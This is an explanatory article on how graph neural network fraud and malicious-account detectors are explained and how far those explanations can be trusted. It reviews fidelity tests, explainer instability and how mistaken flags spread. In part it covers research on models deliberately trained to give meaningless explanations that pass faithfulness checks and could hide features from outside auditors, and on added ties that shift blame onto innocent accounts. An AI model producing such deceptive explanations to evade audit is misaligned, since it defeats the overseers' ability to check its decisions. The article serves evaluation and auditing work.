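| GNNExplainer | 45% | 69% | 90% |
| Edge betweenness | 47% | 72% | 90% |

GNNExplainer found between two and three of the experts' top five ties, far more than chance would, and Rao and colleagues call this strong agreement. But edge betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths through the cluster use a given tie, did just as well, and it doesn't use the model at all. Twelve other measures of a tie's position in the network gave similar results.

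The experts may have rated central items as important because they looked central. The explainer may favour the same ties for other reasons, such as their closeness to the transaction. The overlap therefore doesn't show that GNNExplainer found what the detector relied on. The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since agreement between experts averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random ratings scored about 0.

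Rao and colleagues then combined GNNExplainer with edge betweenness, learning how to mix the two from 21 clusters and testing the result on the other 20. They report that the hybrid consistently beats either method by itself. For the top five ties, however, the better version of the hybrid scored 45.55%, against 45.54% for betweenness alone. The clearest gain was for the top ten ties, at 81% against 78%, but 20 clusters are too few to draw a strong conclusion from that difference.

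Their individual cases show more convincingly what an explainer is good for. In one, the detector gave an innocent transaction a fraud score of 0.972, and the explanation highlighted its link to a shipping address that many fraudulent transactions had used. Investigators looked into the account and cleared it. In another, the highlighted ties led to a warehouse address that served many buyers and had received both fraudulent and legitimate orders. The investigators thought that some of the legitimate labels might be wrong, because banks report stolen cards late or not at all, or that a fraudster might be building up trustworthy-looking accounts. In both cases investigators could use the explanation to decide where to look, but they needed other evidence to reach a conclusion.

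### Combining explainers

In *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values*, an undergraduate dissertation from the National University of Singapore, Dao (2023) tries to fix the mask's lack of direction. Dao adapts eBay's detector to synthetic payment data from J.P. Morgan and gives the analyst a GNNExplainer subgraph, Shapley values for the transaction's features, and Shapley values for removing each tie.

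In one case, the model flagged a withdrawal as fraud. The subgraph showed that the client had made several quick payments to accounts in countries such as Gabon shortly beforehand. The Shapley values showed that removing the tie between client and withdrawal would push the prediction towards "not fraud", and that the short time since the previous transaction had pushed it towards "fraud". Together, they suggest that someone had stolen the account and was emptying it quickly. The subgraph alone would not have shown the analyst whether the timing raised or lowered the model's fraud prediction.

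Dao's evidence is limited to a few cases, all from a simulator whose fraud patterns are simpler than real ones, and Dao did not test whether analysts made better decisions. Dao also warns that the three parts can contradict one another and leaves the analyst to resolve the conflict, which is a lot of work when a subgraph can contain up to 96 nodes.

### Building the explanation into the model

The methods described so far all explain a model after training. Other models produce an explanation as part of making the prediction, and Kakkad and colleagues describe several. GSAT learns a probability of keeping each tie, drops ties at random according to those probabilities, and predicts from the rest, so a tie with a low probability is unlikely to influence the result. SEGNN finds the labelled nodes whose features and surroundings are most like those of the new node, and predicts from them. For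 a flagged account, its explanation would be a list of similar accounts that reviewers had already judged.

B-cos GNNs, which Groß and colleagues developed, go further and split the output into exact shares. In an ordinary neural network layer, added constants and non-linear functions make it hard to say how much each input contributed. A B-cos layer instead computes

$$\text{output} = \|x\| \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B} \cdot \text{sign}\big(\cos(x, \hat{w})\big)$$

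where $x$ is the input, $\hat{w}$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $\cos(x, \hat{w})$ measures how closely the two point in the same direction. With $B$ above 1, the layer responds strongly only to inputs that match its weights. For any given input, the whole network then reduces to one multiplication, $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, and each feature of each account contributes a definite amount to the total.

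The sum version of the four-account example has this property, with A contributing 0.9 of T's total of 2.0, or 45%. B-cos GNNs keep the shares exact through several layers.

On three benchmarks with known answers, B-cos GNNs identified the right nodes much more accurately than GNNExplainer did, and took about a millisecond per explanation. Compared with an ordinary GNN, their F1 score was lower on two sets of molecules (0.72 against 0.80, and 0.73 against 0.79), about the same on a synthetic network, and higher on images of digits (0.93 against 0.86). Groß and colleagues did not test fraud detection. Their method works only for models that add up messages, so it does not work for the toy model, which averages them. It also assigns credit to accounts and features but not to the ties between accounts. A reviewer could learn that A mattered, but would have to infer whether that was because of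 a friendship or a shared phone.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

Groß and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Cynthia Rudin for the view that high-stakes domains should rely on models that people can interpret by design. The argument is easy to apply to account bans, because an explainer is a second procedure added to the model, and its description can be wrong just as the model's judgement can. The explainers in the table gave different results for B, which cannot happen when the model's own arithmetic is the explanation.

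Interpretable models can be less accurate, as Groß and colleagues found on molecules, and a less accurate model can flag more innocent people. But the more complicated graph model isn't always the more accurate one. On Nguyen and colleagues' Bitcoin data, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and passes no messages, had a precision of 95.8% on wallets, against 80.2% for their GNN. Out of 100 flagged wallets, that is about 4 mistakes against 20. Nguyen and colleagues defend the GNN because it can point to the surrounding network when it explains a flag, but that advantage doesn't justify wrongly flagging the owners of about 16 more wallets.

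XGBoost is not readable either, since it adds up the results of many trees. Nguyen and colleagues mention a related model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, that aims to be both accurate and understandable, but did not test it. The Bitcoin result therefore weakens the case for an opaque GNN but does not prove that a readable model would do as well. The accuracy argument is stronger on WeChat Pay's data, where the GNN-based Grad did much better than a support vector machine.

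A graph model can be used only to choose which accounts to review, leaving a reviewer or a fixed rule to decide based on what each account did. An opaque model does much less harm in this role, but only if the reviewer or rule actually makes the decision. If reviewers approve nearly every flag, the model is still making the decisions.

A simple model is also easier for outsiders to work out, which could help attackers evade it. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable models may be easier to attack.

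Interpretability also does not resolve the main objection to guilt by association. Anyone can redo the four-account model's arithmetic by hand, but the model still flags T because of A and B. Platforms that want accurate explanations have good reason to prefer interpretable models, but they would still need a justification for banning T.

### Rules that describe the whole model

Explaining flags one at a time is a slow way to learn how a model behaves in general. An auditor who reads 500 explanations would have to notice unaided that many involve shared devices. Ying and colleagues proposed aligning the explanatory subgraphs of many accounts with the same label and extracting the part they share. This suits molecules, where the same structure recurs exactly, better than social networks, where two accounts almost never have identical surroundings.

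Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, look for typical accounts instead. Their method has four steps:

1. For each label, find nodes that the GNN represents in much the same way as many other nodes with that label. These are the exemplars.
2. Choose a small set of exemplars that together cover as many nodes as possible.
3. Give a language model a summary of some nodes that an exemplar covers and some that it doesn't, including their features and the mix of labels among their neighbours. The language model writes a short program that separates the two groups, then revises it using the cases it got wrong.
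4. Translate each program into a plain sentence. A node fits the label if it satisfies the rule of at least one exemplar.

They give an invented example of a rule for fraud, something like "sends more than ten payments a week, averaging under $100, and transacts at a different rate from most of its neighbours". Here the language model writes rules for a whole class rather than a report on each flagged person.

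On eight datasets, the rules matched the GNN's predictions for 78% to 93% of nodes. None of the datasets involved fraud. Where malicious accounts are rare, a high match rate can mislead in the same way as high accuracy, so an auditor should ask how many of the flagged accounts the rules cover.

In a survey, 60 people compared the written rules with subgraph diagrams and preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons. The survey measured only preference, so it doesn't show that the text helped them understand the model better.

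The best evidence that such rules could help auditors is that one exposed a GNN's mistake. In a dataset of active and inactive users of a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly have ties to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described them as surrounded by other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues first suspected the rule was wrong, then checked the GNN's predictions and found that the rule described the model accurately. The GNN had wrongly labelled the neighbours as inactive too, apparently because it had learned that users connect with others like themselves, which holds for the active majority.

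A model of malicious accounts could go wrong in the same way, by learning that anyone near a flagged account is suspicious. An explanation of a single decision would not reveal this, because a tie to a fraudster seems like a plausible reason to flag someone. A rule such as "flag any account with three or more flagged followers" lets an auditor see that the policy would catch people who never chose those followers.

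## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

eBay's fraud experts largely agreed with GNNExplainer about which ties mattered, but they agreed just as well with a ranking that never used the model. An explanation can therefore look right to an expert without describing what the model computed. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it matches what people expect, and faithful if it matches the model's own computation.

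In the four-account example, "T's posts look like spam" would be a plausible reason for flagging account T, but it would be unfaithful because T's own behaviour supplies only 0.05 of the 0.50 average. "T has ties to A and B" is faithful, though a reviewer who knows that A is T's sister may think it a poor reason to suspect T.

A large model does too much arithmetic for anyone to check an explanation by reading through it, so most tests of faithfulness change the input network and run the model again.

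### Keeping the named ties and removing them

If an explainer has named the right ties, the model should still flag T when it sees only those ties. This property is called sufficiency. The flag should also disappear when the tester removes those ties and leaves the rest, which is called necessity. The usual measures are known as fidelity scores:

$$\text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(R) \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus R)$$

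Here $f$ is the account's score, $G$ is the full set of ties and $R$ is the set the explainer selected. Fid₋ measures sufficiency and should be close to zero. Fid₊ measures necessity and should be large. The table gives both for four possible explanations of T's score of 0.73.

| Named ties | Score with only these ties | Fid₋ | Score without them | Fid₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
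| A and B | 0.91 | −0.18 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| A, B and C | 0.73 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.91 | −0.18 |

A and B pass both tests. The model flags T when given only those two ties, and without them T's score is far below the threshold of 0.70.

Fid₋ is harder to interpret. Some researchers treat lower values as better, which ranks "A and B" first. Others ignore the sign and look only at how far the score moved, which ranks "A" above "A and B". Naming every tie gives zero either way, because nothing is removed from the graph. An explanation that lists all 200 of an account's ties is perfectly sufficient but useless to a reviewer, so fidelity scores are only comparable between explanations of similar size.

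An explanation can also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose again that T has two more suspicious neighbours, D at 0.9 and E at 0.8. A and B would still be enough to flag T, but removing them would leave the score at 0.73 because of D and E. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found more generally that the many published measures of faithfulness are not interchangeable, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

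### When removal creates a strange network

Both tests run the model on networks that may be unlike any in its training data (out-of-distribution inputs). If the score changes, it may be because the model lost important evidence or because the input is unfamiliar.

A sufficiency test could easily pass a wrong explanation of why an account was flagged. Suppose an established account has 200 ties, and an explainer attributes the flag to five of them. The test deletes the other 195, which makes the account look new. Malicious accounts tend to be new, so the model might give a high score to any account with five ties. In that case, the explanation would pass whichever five ties it named. A tester can check for this by keeping five random ties instead and seeing whether the score is just as high.

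Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, included random ties as a baseline when they compared explainers on synthetic networks, molecules and images of digits. They also scored the known correct explanation of each item and its reverse, which gives the most weight to the least important ties. On one synthetic dataset, random ties got the best sufficiency score. On the digits, the reversed explanation scored best by a wide margin. The results on molecules partly explain why. Given only the fragment that makes a molecule toxic, the model represented it much like a non-toxic molecule, because it had never been given such a fragment alone.

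One repair is to let the model get used to the altered networks. Amara and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the ties in every network by the explainer's weights.
2. Remove the top 10% from both the training and the test networks.
3. Train the model a little further on the reduced training networks, then measure its accuracy on the reduced test networks.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on.

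If accuracy falls, the removed ties carried information that the model could not recover from the rest. By this measure, many popular explainers, including gradient methods, were no better than choosing ties at random. GNNExplainer did better than both the gradient methods and removing ties one at a time.

However, the retrained model may have learned to use ties that the model that made the decision ignored, so accuracy could stay high even if the original model relied on the removed ties. The result also describes an explainer's average performance over a dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of T's flag is right. Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure for occasional checks because retraining takes a lot of computation.

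Another repair leaves the model alone and makes smaller changes to the network. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, replace the necessity score with

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus R_\alpha)\big]$$

where $R_\alpha$ is a random selection that includes each named tie with probability $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many selections. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the test removes about a tenth of the named ties at a time, so the altered networks stay close to real ones. The sufficiency version keeps all the named ties and removes each of the others with a 10% chance.

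To see which measure works better, Zheng and colleagues took networks with a known correct explanation and damaged the explanation step by step, dropping correct ties and adding wrong ones. A good necessity score should fall as the damage grows, so the rank correlation between the two should be −1. The robust version came within 0.01 of that in seven of eight tests, compared with one for the ordinary version.

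Four of those tests are especially relevant to accounts because the model had to classify individual nodes. In all four, the ordinary necessity score tended to rise as the explanation got worse, with correlations between 0.10 and 1.00. The robust score was almost perfect in three, but in the fourth it was exactly backwards, also rising as the explanation got worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model in that test had not learned the task well.

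Testing with small changes can understate the importance of ties that substitute for one another. In T's original network, the robust necessity of A and B is 0.06. With D and E added, removing all four suspicious ties would lower the score by 0.82, but their robust necessity is only 0.02 because the test removes a tenth of them at a time, which is almost never enough to change the score much. Robust necessity is useful for ranking explanations of the same decision, but a single value means little by itself.

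*F-Fidelity* (2024) combines these ideas by fine-tuning the model for the evaluation, and reports better results than earlier measures on several kinds of data. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to how explainers mask ties. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 removes information and also makes the message smaller, and the shrinkage builds up over several rounds of message passing. It shifted the model's internal state even when they kept exactly the correct ties. Their alternative mixes each message with random noise of the same size:

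$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

where $m$ is the original message, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\rho$ sets how much of the original survives. The average size stays the same whatever the value of $\rho$. An explainer built on this method agreed better with known explanations on eight benchmarks than the best earlier ones did.

None of these repairs fully solves the problem. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) sensibly uses fidelity scores only to compare methods tested in the same way.

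### Two meanings of "remove"

A tester, like an explainer, can either delete a tie or silence it, which means setting its message to zero while still counting it in the average. For the same model and account, this choice decides whether the explanation "A and B" passes the sufficiency test. T scores 0.91 and is flagged if the tester deletes C, but scores 0.68 and isn't flagged if the tester silences C.

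Silencing a tie, which means setting its message to zero, gives the same result as deleting it if the model sums messages, because adding zero changes nothing. If the model averages messages, normalises by degree or uses attention, only deleting the tie changes how much the remaining ties count.

Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much the choice between deleting and silencing ties matters. They trained Xu and colleagues' sum model, Kipf and Welling's model and an attention model called GATv2 on nine datasets. For each combination of model and dataset they used, they trained 40 versions, with different random starting points and between two and five rounds of message passing. They ranked the ties in each test network twice, using an explainer based on deletion and the same explainer based on silencing. They then removed the top-ranked ties by each method, up to half the network, and recorded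 how far the model's output fell.

With the sum model, the two ways of removing a tie gave the same results apart from rounding error, as the theory predicts. The other two models gave eleven usable combinations of model and dataset. In ten of these, the comparison between the two rankings depended on how the test removed ties. In nine, each ranking produced the larger fall when the test removed ties in the way used to build that ranking. Someone comparing two explainers could therefore determine the winner, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how the test removes ties.

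The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. The same ranking scored differently under the two meanings in seven of the 11 cases, but each version did better under its own meaning in only four. Repeated runs on the same network also often gave different results, which makes those findings less certain. In some cases, even switching between the model's raw output and the probability calculated from it reversed the comparison.

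Di Mauro and colleagues don't regard either meaning as correct in general, because they answer different questions. Deletion shows what would have happened if A had never connected to T, while silencing shows what would have happened if the tie existed but A's message had not arrived. A flagged person or a reviewer almost certainly wants to know the effect of deletion. Yet the version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a software library for building GNNs, masks messages after the model has set their weights, which corresponds to silencing. A platform that uses the default could therefore show reviewers the effect of silencing instead.

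### Explanations that pass without explaining

Some models have built-in explanations. One part of the model, the extractor, picks out a small piece of the network, and another part, the classifier, makes the prediction from that piece. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an explanation can be meaningless, even though it seems faithful by design.

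In their example, each network contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are always present. The task is to tell whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means yes and green means no. The model is right every time, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

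The same thing could happen on a social platform. Suppose every new account automatically follows two official accounts, Help and News. An extractor could count an account's suspicious neighbours and select the tie to Help as its explanation if there are many, or the tie to News if there are few. The classifier would then flag every account whose explanation was Help. These flags would be as accurate as flags based directly on the count, but a flagged person who asked why would learn only that they follow Help, as every new account does.

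Azzolin and colleagues proved that several models with built-in explanations can reach the best possible accuracy while giving meaningless explanations. These include GSAT, which learns a probability of keeping each tie. They then deliberately trained three models to give meaningless explanations, such as background pixels for images of digits and punctuation for sentences. In 11 of 12 cases, the explanations closely matched the ones the models were trained to give, and accuracy was usually about normal.

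These planted explanations let them test measures of faithfulness, since a good measure should reject such explanations. The table shows the percentage of planted explanations that each of four measures rejected for GSAT.

| Measure | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sufficiency | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Ordinary necessity | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Robust sufficiency | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
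| Extension Sufficiency Test | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Robust fidelity did well on digits and molecules but missed most of the planted explanations elsewhere. It removes only ties between nodes, and the model of the coloured networks relies on counting nodes. The ordinary sufficiency test can fail on the same example. If the tester keeps only the green node, the red and blue counts are equal at zero, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction does not change.

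The Extension Sufficiency Test, which Azzolin and colleagues introduced, keeps the named part and adds back other parts of the network in many different combinations:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. If any combination changes the prediction, the explanation has left out something that mattered.

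Suppose an explainer names only A for T. With that tie alone, the score is 0.82, so A passes the ordinary sufficiency test. But adding C back lowers the score to 0.50 and removes the flag, so A fails the new test. The explanation "A and B" passes the new test because the model flags T with or without C.

The test can wrongly reject a faithful explanation if one of the combinations is unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider accepting a misleading explanation the worse mistake. The test also can't detect unnecessary ties in an explanation. An explanation that names every tie passes automatically because there is nothing left to add.

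Meaningless explanations also appeared when nobody had planted them. One model, trained in the ordinary way with a preference for short explanations, classified 87% of the digits correctly but gave background pixels as its explanations. The new test rejected over 99% of these explanations. GSAT, trained on the same digits, picked out the digit, and the test rejected only 2% of its explanations. On sentences, GSAT gave the whole sentence as its explanation every time and passed every test.

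Deliberately planting a false explanation requires control over the model's training, which the platform has. An outside auditor who only reads the explanations could therefore miss that the model uses a feature the platform wants to hide. To test the explanations, the auditor needs to be able to submit altered social networks to the model.

### Running the model on its own explanation

Models with built-in explanations can be checked in an easier way. The tester reruns the model on only the part of the network identified in its explanation and checks whether the new explanation identifies the same part. If the decision was really based on the ties in the first explanation, the second should match it. A mismatch is called self-inconsistency, and researchers have found it in every main type of these models.

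Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, explain that the model rates a tie using representations that message passing has already mixed with information from the surrounding network. Cutting the network down to the explanation changes those surroundings, so some ratings change too.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's explanation for T lists any neighbour whose suspicion value is at least 1.3 times the average for T and its neighbours. The average is 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.65, and the explanation lists A and B. Removing C in the second run raises the average to 0.63 and the cut-off to 0.82. A, at 0.9, stays in the explanation, but B, at 0.8, drops out because its place depended on C being there.

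On benchmarks with known explanations, the ties that changed were mostly the unimportant ones. Tai and colleagues therefore reduce each tie's weight according to how much it changed between the runs:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the tie's weights in the first and second runs and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. This needs only one more run of the model, which adds 4–6% to the computation. Across four models and four datasets, it brought the explanations closer to the known ones in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. But in some cases the corrected explanations did worse on the sufficiency test, so agreement with the known explanation and faithfulness to the model did not always improve together.

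In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026), Tai, Zhong and colleagues fine-tune a model to reproduce its own explanations and report better explanations on several measures.

A consistent explanation can still be meaningless. In the coloured networks, if the model is given only the green node, the explanation will be the green node again. Consistency is therefore better for finding bad explanations than for confirming good ones.

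### Comparing with a known answer

Many of these studies judge explainers by whether they find a pattern that the researchers planted, such as the house shapes in Ying and colleagues' networks. The method is simple, but it assumes that the model uses the pattern. If the model has learned a shortcut instead, a faithful explainer would identify the shortcut and score poorly.

Armgaan and colleagues ran into this problem with the question-and-answer site, where a rule that seemed wrong accurately described the GNN's mistake. They would have discarded the rule if they had scored it against the true pattern of ties.

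An explanation can also match the known answer but omit information the model used. Azzolin and colleagues trained models to name almost exactly the parts that people consider correct, but the models also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. Scoring the explanations against the known answer would not have revealed this.

Groß and colleagues cite evidence that in many of the benchmarks, either a model can succeed without using the network's structure or several parts of the network reveal the same answer. They chose datasets that require both the features and the ties, which makes the model more likely to need the planted pattern.

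A known answer describes the world, so matching it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that even a very faithful explanation may name features that are only correlated with the true cause. They propose training new models to focus on the parts an explainer named, then testing them on a different kind of data. If the explainer found real causes, the new models should handle the change better.

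That would be useful to a platform whose bots keep changing their behaviour. But an explainer could do well on this test by finding the real cause while ignoring what the model did.

### Have researchers run these tests on accounts?

None of these studies experimented on malicious-account or fraud networks. Most of the experiments used molecules, synthetic networks and images of digits. The model usually classified a whole network at once, whereas a platform classifies individual accounts within one huge network. Zheng and colleagues tested the classification of individual nodes, but only in small synthetic networks. Azzolin and colleagues argue that their findings also apply to individual nodes, but they did not test this. Only Di Mauro and colleagues used data from a social platform, a Reddit dataset, and there too the model classified whole networks.

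Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest test on fraud data. When they kept only the chosen ties of a Bitcoin wallet, its fraud probability rose. By the formula above, the sufficiency score was −0.05 with ten ties and −0.12 with six. Rao and colleagues' comparison with eBay's experts measured plausibility.

It isn't clear how well the results carry over to social networks. Accounts often have hundreds of ties, so there are far more combinations to test. Cutting such an account down to a few ties also changes it much more than removing a few bonds changes a molecule. A platform could find out by running the tests on its own flagged accounts, since it has both the model and the network. Azzolin and colleagues allowed 50 altered networks per explanation, so checking 100,000 flags would take five million extra runs of the model. A random sample of 1,000 flags would take 50,000 runs and give a rough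 estimate of how often the explainer fails.

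## Can an explanation blame the wrong people?

An explanation for flagging one account also names other accounts, so it can cast suspicion on the wrong people. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. A GNN correctly flags a Facebook user as malicious, and the sensible explanation is the user's ties to other malicious users. Someone then adds ties between this user and some ordinary users. The model still flags the user, but the explainer now attributes the flag to the ordinary users, which suggests that they should be flagged too.

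New ties can lead a platform to blame the wrong people only if the model still flags the account after the ties are added, the explanation includes those ties, and someone at the platform treats the people identified in it as suspects.

### From friend to suspect

New ties to ordinary users can easily undo a flag. In the four-account example, one more friend with a suspicion value of 0.1 lowers T's score from 0.73 to 0.55, below the threshold of 0.70. So the scenario needs an account with more evidence against it. Suppose T also has ties to D and E, whose suspicion values of 0.9 and 0.8 bring its score to 0.90. If T then befriends two ordinary users, F and G, with values of 0.1 each, the score falls to 0.71 and the model still flags T, but a third such friend would drop the score below the threshold.

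Whether the explainer names F and G depends on how it works. Deleting the tie to F raises T's score to 0.81, so an explainer based on deletion would correctly treat F as evidence in T's favour. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradients, which removes their sign. The gradient is 0.11 for A and D, −0.10 for C, F and G, and 0.08 for B and E. This method would therefore rank the ties to A, D and the three ordinary accounts (C, F and G) as T's five most important, leaving out B and E, two of the four suspicious accounts.

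A faithful explanation can name innocent people too. A model may have learned that accounts that contact dozens of unrelated strangers in a day tend to be spammers. A faithful explanation of why the model flagged a spammer would then list those strangers, who are the spammer's victims.

The weakest inference is that an account is suspect because it appears in an explanation. The explainer identifies the ties that T's score depends on, but it doesn't assess whether C broke a rule. To see how the model rates C, the platform can check C's own score. If C's only tie is to T, C's average is 0.15 and its score is 0.08, far below the threshold. That score already takes the tie to T into account, so C's appearance in T's explanation adds nothing to the case against C.

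Investigators have good reason to follow ties outward from a known offender, as PromoGuardian does at Meituan. But the evidence comes from the tie, which was in the platform's records before anyone ran an explainer. At most, investigators can use the explanation to decide where to look first, as they did at eBay.

### How easily the named ties change

In experiments on molecules, Li, Pang and colleagues found that changing two ties could alter up to 70% of the ties an explainer highlighted while the model's prediction stayed the same. On Reddit discussion threads, the figure was 48% for GNNExplainer and 57% for GSAT. On a network of Amazon products that customers buy together, ten changes altered 32% to 42% of the highlighted ties, depending on the explainer.

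These percentages count the original ties that dropped out of the explanation but not what replaced them, so the experiments didn't test whether innocent accounts took the place of guilty ones. The experiments used a small GNN on 40 molecules, 40 threads and 40 products, along with synthetic networks. None of them involved detecting malicious accounts, so applying the results to social platforms is an inference.

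Explanations also shift when nobody is trying to change them. In the same experiments, random changes to two ties altered about a third of the ties that GNNExplainer listed, for both threads and molecules. Social networks change constantly as people make friends and leave groups, so a platform that explained the same flag a week later might get a noticeably different list. However, GNNExplainer can give different answers for the same network, so the changed ties may not account for the whole third.

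### Different answers from the same network

GNNExplainer can start from random weights and adjust them step by step, so two runs can select different ties. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran it five times on each of five datasets without changing the data. On average, two runs differed on 37% of the selected ties in the most consistent dataset and 77% in the least consistent, a set of molecules.

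Repeated runs of the same explanation method can pick out different ties. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) compared the top six ties from repeated runs, using a distance that is zero when the lists match. The average distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. Adding a training goal that keeps the model's internal representation of the explanation close to that of the full network cut these averages to 2.13 and 0.13.

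Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, looked at features instead of ties. They trained GNNs to distinguish random networks in which most nodes have a similar number of ties from those in which a few nodes have very many. The models classified every network correctly, and theory suggests that a node's number of ties should be the most informative feature. But GNNExplainer often gave equal or greater importance to other features, such as the average number of ties among a node's neighbours. The importance it gave each feature also changed with the number of rounds of message passing, the length of the representations and the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

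Some variation is reasonable when the model's design changes. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov find the effect of the seed more alarming, because the models were equally accurate whatever the seed. They suggest that the explainer may have wrongly settled on a different answer for the same kind of model, or that the new seed may have produced a model that relies on different features. In the second case, both explanations could be faithful.

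The second cause is also troubling for a flagged person. If a platform retrains its model every week, T could be flagged each time for different reasons, and an explanation from last week's model would no longer describe the current one. *GRAFT* (2026) introduces a method for finding which features a GNN relies on overall. The paper measures how much the method's lists of features overlap when models are trained from different random starting points, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no features in common. The overlap was 1.00 for one combination of dataset and model and 0.11 for another.

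Building the explanation into the model doesn't remove the problem. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that such models also give inconsistent explanations when trained with different random seeds. They attribute this to weak limits on the length of explanations, which let in unnecessary ties that can differ from one model to the next. But when Tai, Liu and colleagues raised the penalty on length to its highest setting in one test, even the important ties became unstable, and the model's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

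The evidence is mixed. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored explainers on the stability of their tie rankings for models that classify individual nodes. Several gradient-based methods scored a perfect 1.00, GNNExplainer 0.96 and GraphMask 0.86. GNNExplainer's high score is hard to reconcile with runs that disagree on most of the ties they name. Most ties get a low weight in every run, so a measure covering every tie may stay high even when the few at the top change.

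Stability also isn't accuracy. Sensitivity analysis involves no random choices, so it would name C, F and G in T's explanation every time.

Counterfactual explanations have a related weakness, because a change that would undo the flag now might not undo it after the network changes. At first, the model would not have flagged T without the tie to A. If T then gains D as a neighbour, deleting A leaves the score at 0.73 and the flag in place. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested several counterfactual explainers on slightly altered networks, typically with one tie or one node affected, and none stayed acceptably reliable across datasets.

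### When direction disappears

Many GNNs treat all ties as mutual, so an explanation may identify the right tie without showing who created it. Account C is a victim if account T sends it spam, but an accomplice if it sends T the stolen photos that T posts. Without the direction of the tie, the two cases look the same.

Sun, Li and Dong (2025), in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured the effect of ignoring the direction of ties on synthetic networks with known correct explanations. In networks where direction mattered, GNNExplainer's AUC for picking out the correct ties was 0.793 when the researchers made every tie mutual and 0.914 when they kept the direction. PGExplainer's AUC rose from 0.778 to 0.905. In undirected networks, the choice made almost no difference.

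Keeping edge direction also changed the GNN's input, so part of the gain may come from a better model rather than a better explainer. Results on real citation and Amazon product networks were more mixed. Keeping direction improved most scores but slightly lowered some of PGExplainer's.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger with money laundering, where an investigator starts from a flagged account and tries to trace where the money went. Without the direction of each payment, the investigator can't tell who paid whom and may pursue the wrong person. On a social platform, the software that displays the explanation can often fix this by adding arrows, even if the model doesn't use direction, because the platform's records usually show who followed or messaged whom. The arrows keep people from misreading C's role, but they don't help if the model wrongly counts C's unwanted follower as a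 friend.

### How one mistake can spread

A wrong mark on one account can raise the scores of the accounts around it. Suppose a reviewer sees C in T's explanation and marks C as malicious, and the platform records this by changing C's suspicion value from 0.1 to 0.9. T's average is then

$$m_T = \frac{0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9}{4} = 0.70$$

and its score rises from 0.73 to 0.95. T has done nothing new. If the platform sends accounts above 0.70 to a reviewer but suspends accounts above 0.90 automatically, the mistake about C costs T the review.

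The mark also raises C's own score from 0.08 to 0.82, but only because the reviewer's conclusion is now part of the model's input. Anyone who checks the decision by running the model on C will therefore get a score that appears to confirm it.

The error can then reach people with no connection to T. Suppose C has a friend, H, who joined last week, has a value of 0.1 and no other ties. Before the mistake, H's score was 0.05. With C at 0.9, H's average is 0.50 and H's score is 0.73, enough for a flag. An explainer would correctly report that the tie to C caused the flag, and a reviewer who looked C up would find an account already marked as malicious. The flag on H would therefore look well supported, as would any later flags that spread the same way.

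Mistakes can spread through suspicion values only if the platform puts the outcome of a review into a feature that the model reads. In the four-account example, the suspicion value is supposed to come from the account's own behaviour, so marking C this way breaks the design. Mistakes can also spread through training labels, which is harder to avoid because detection systems such as Grad learn from reviewers' decisions.

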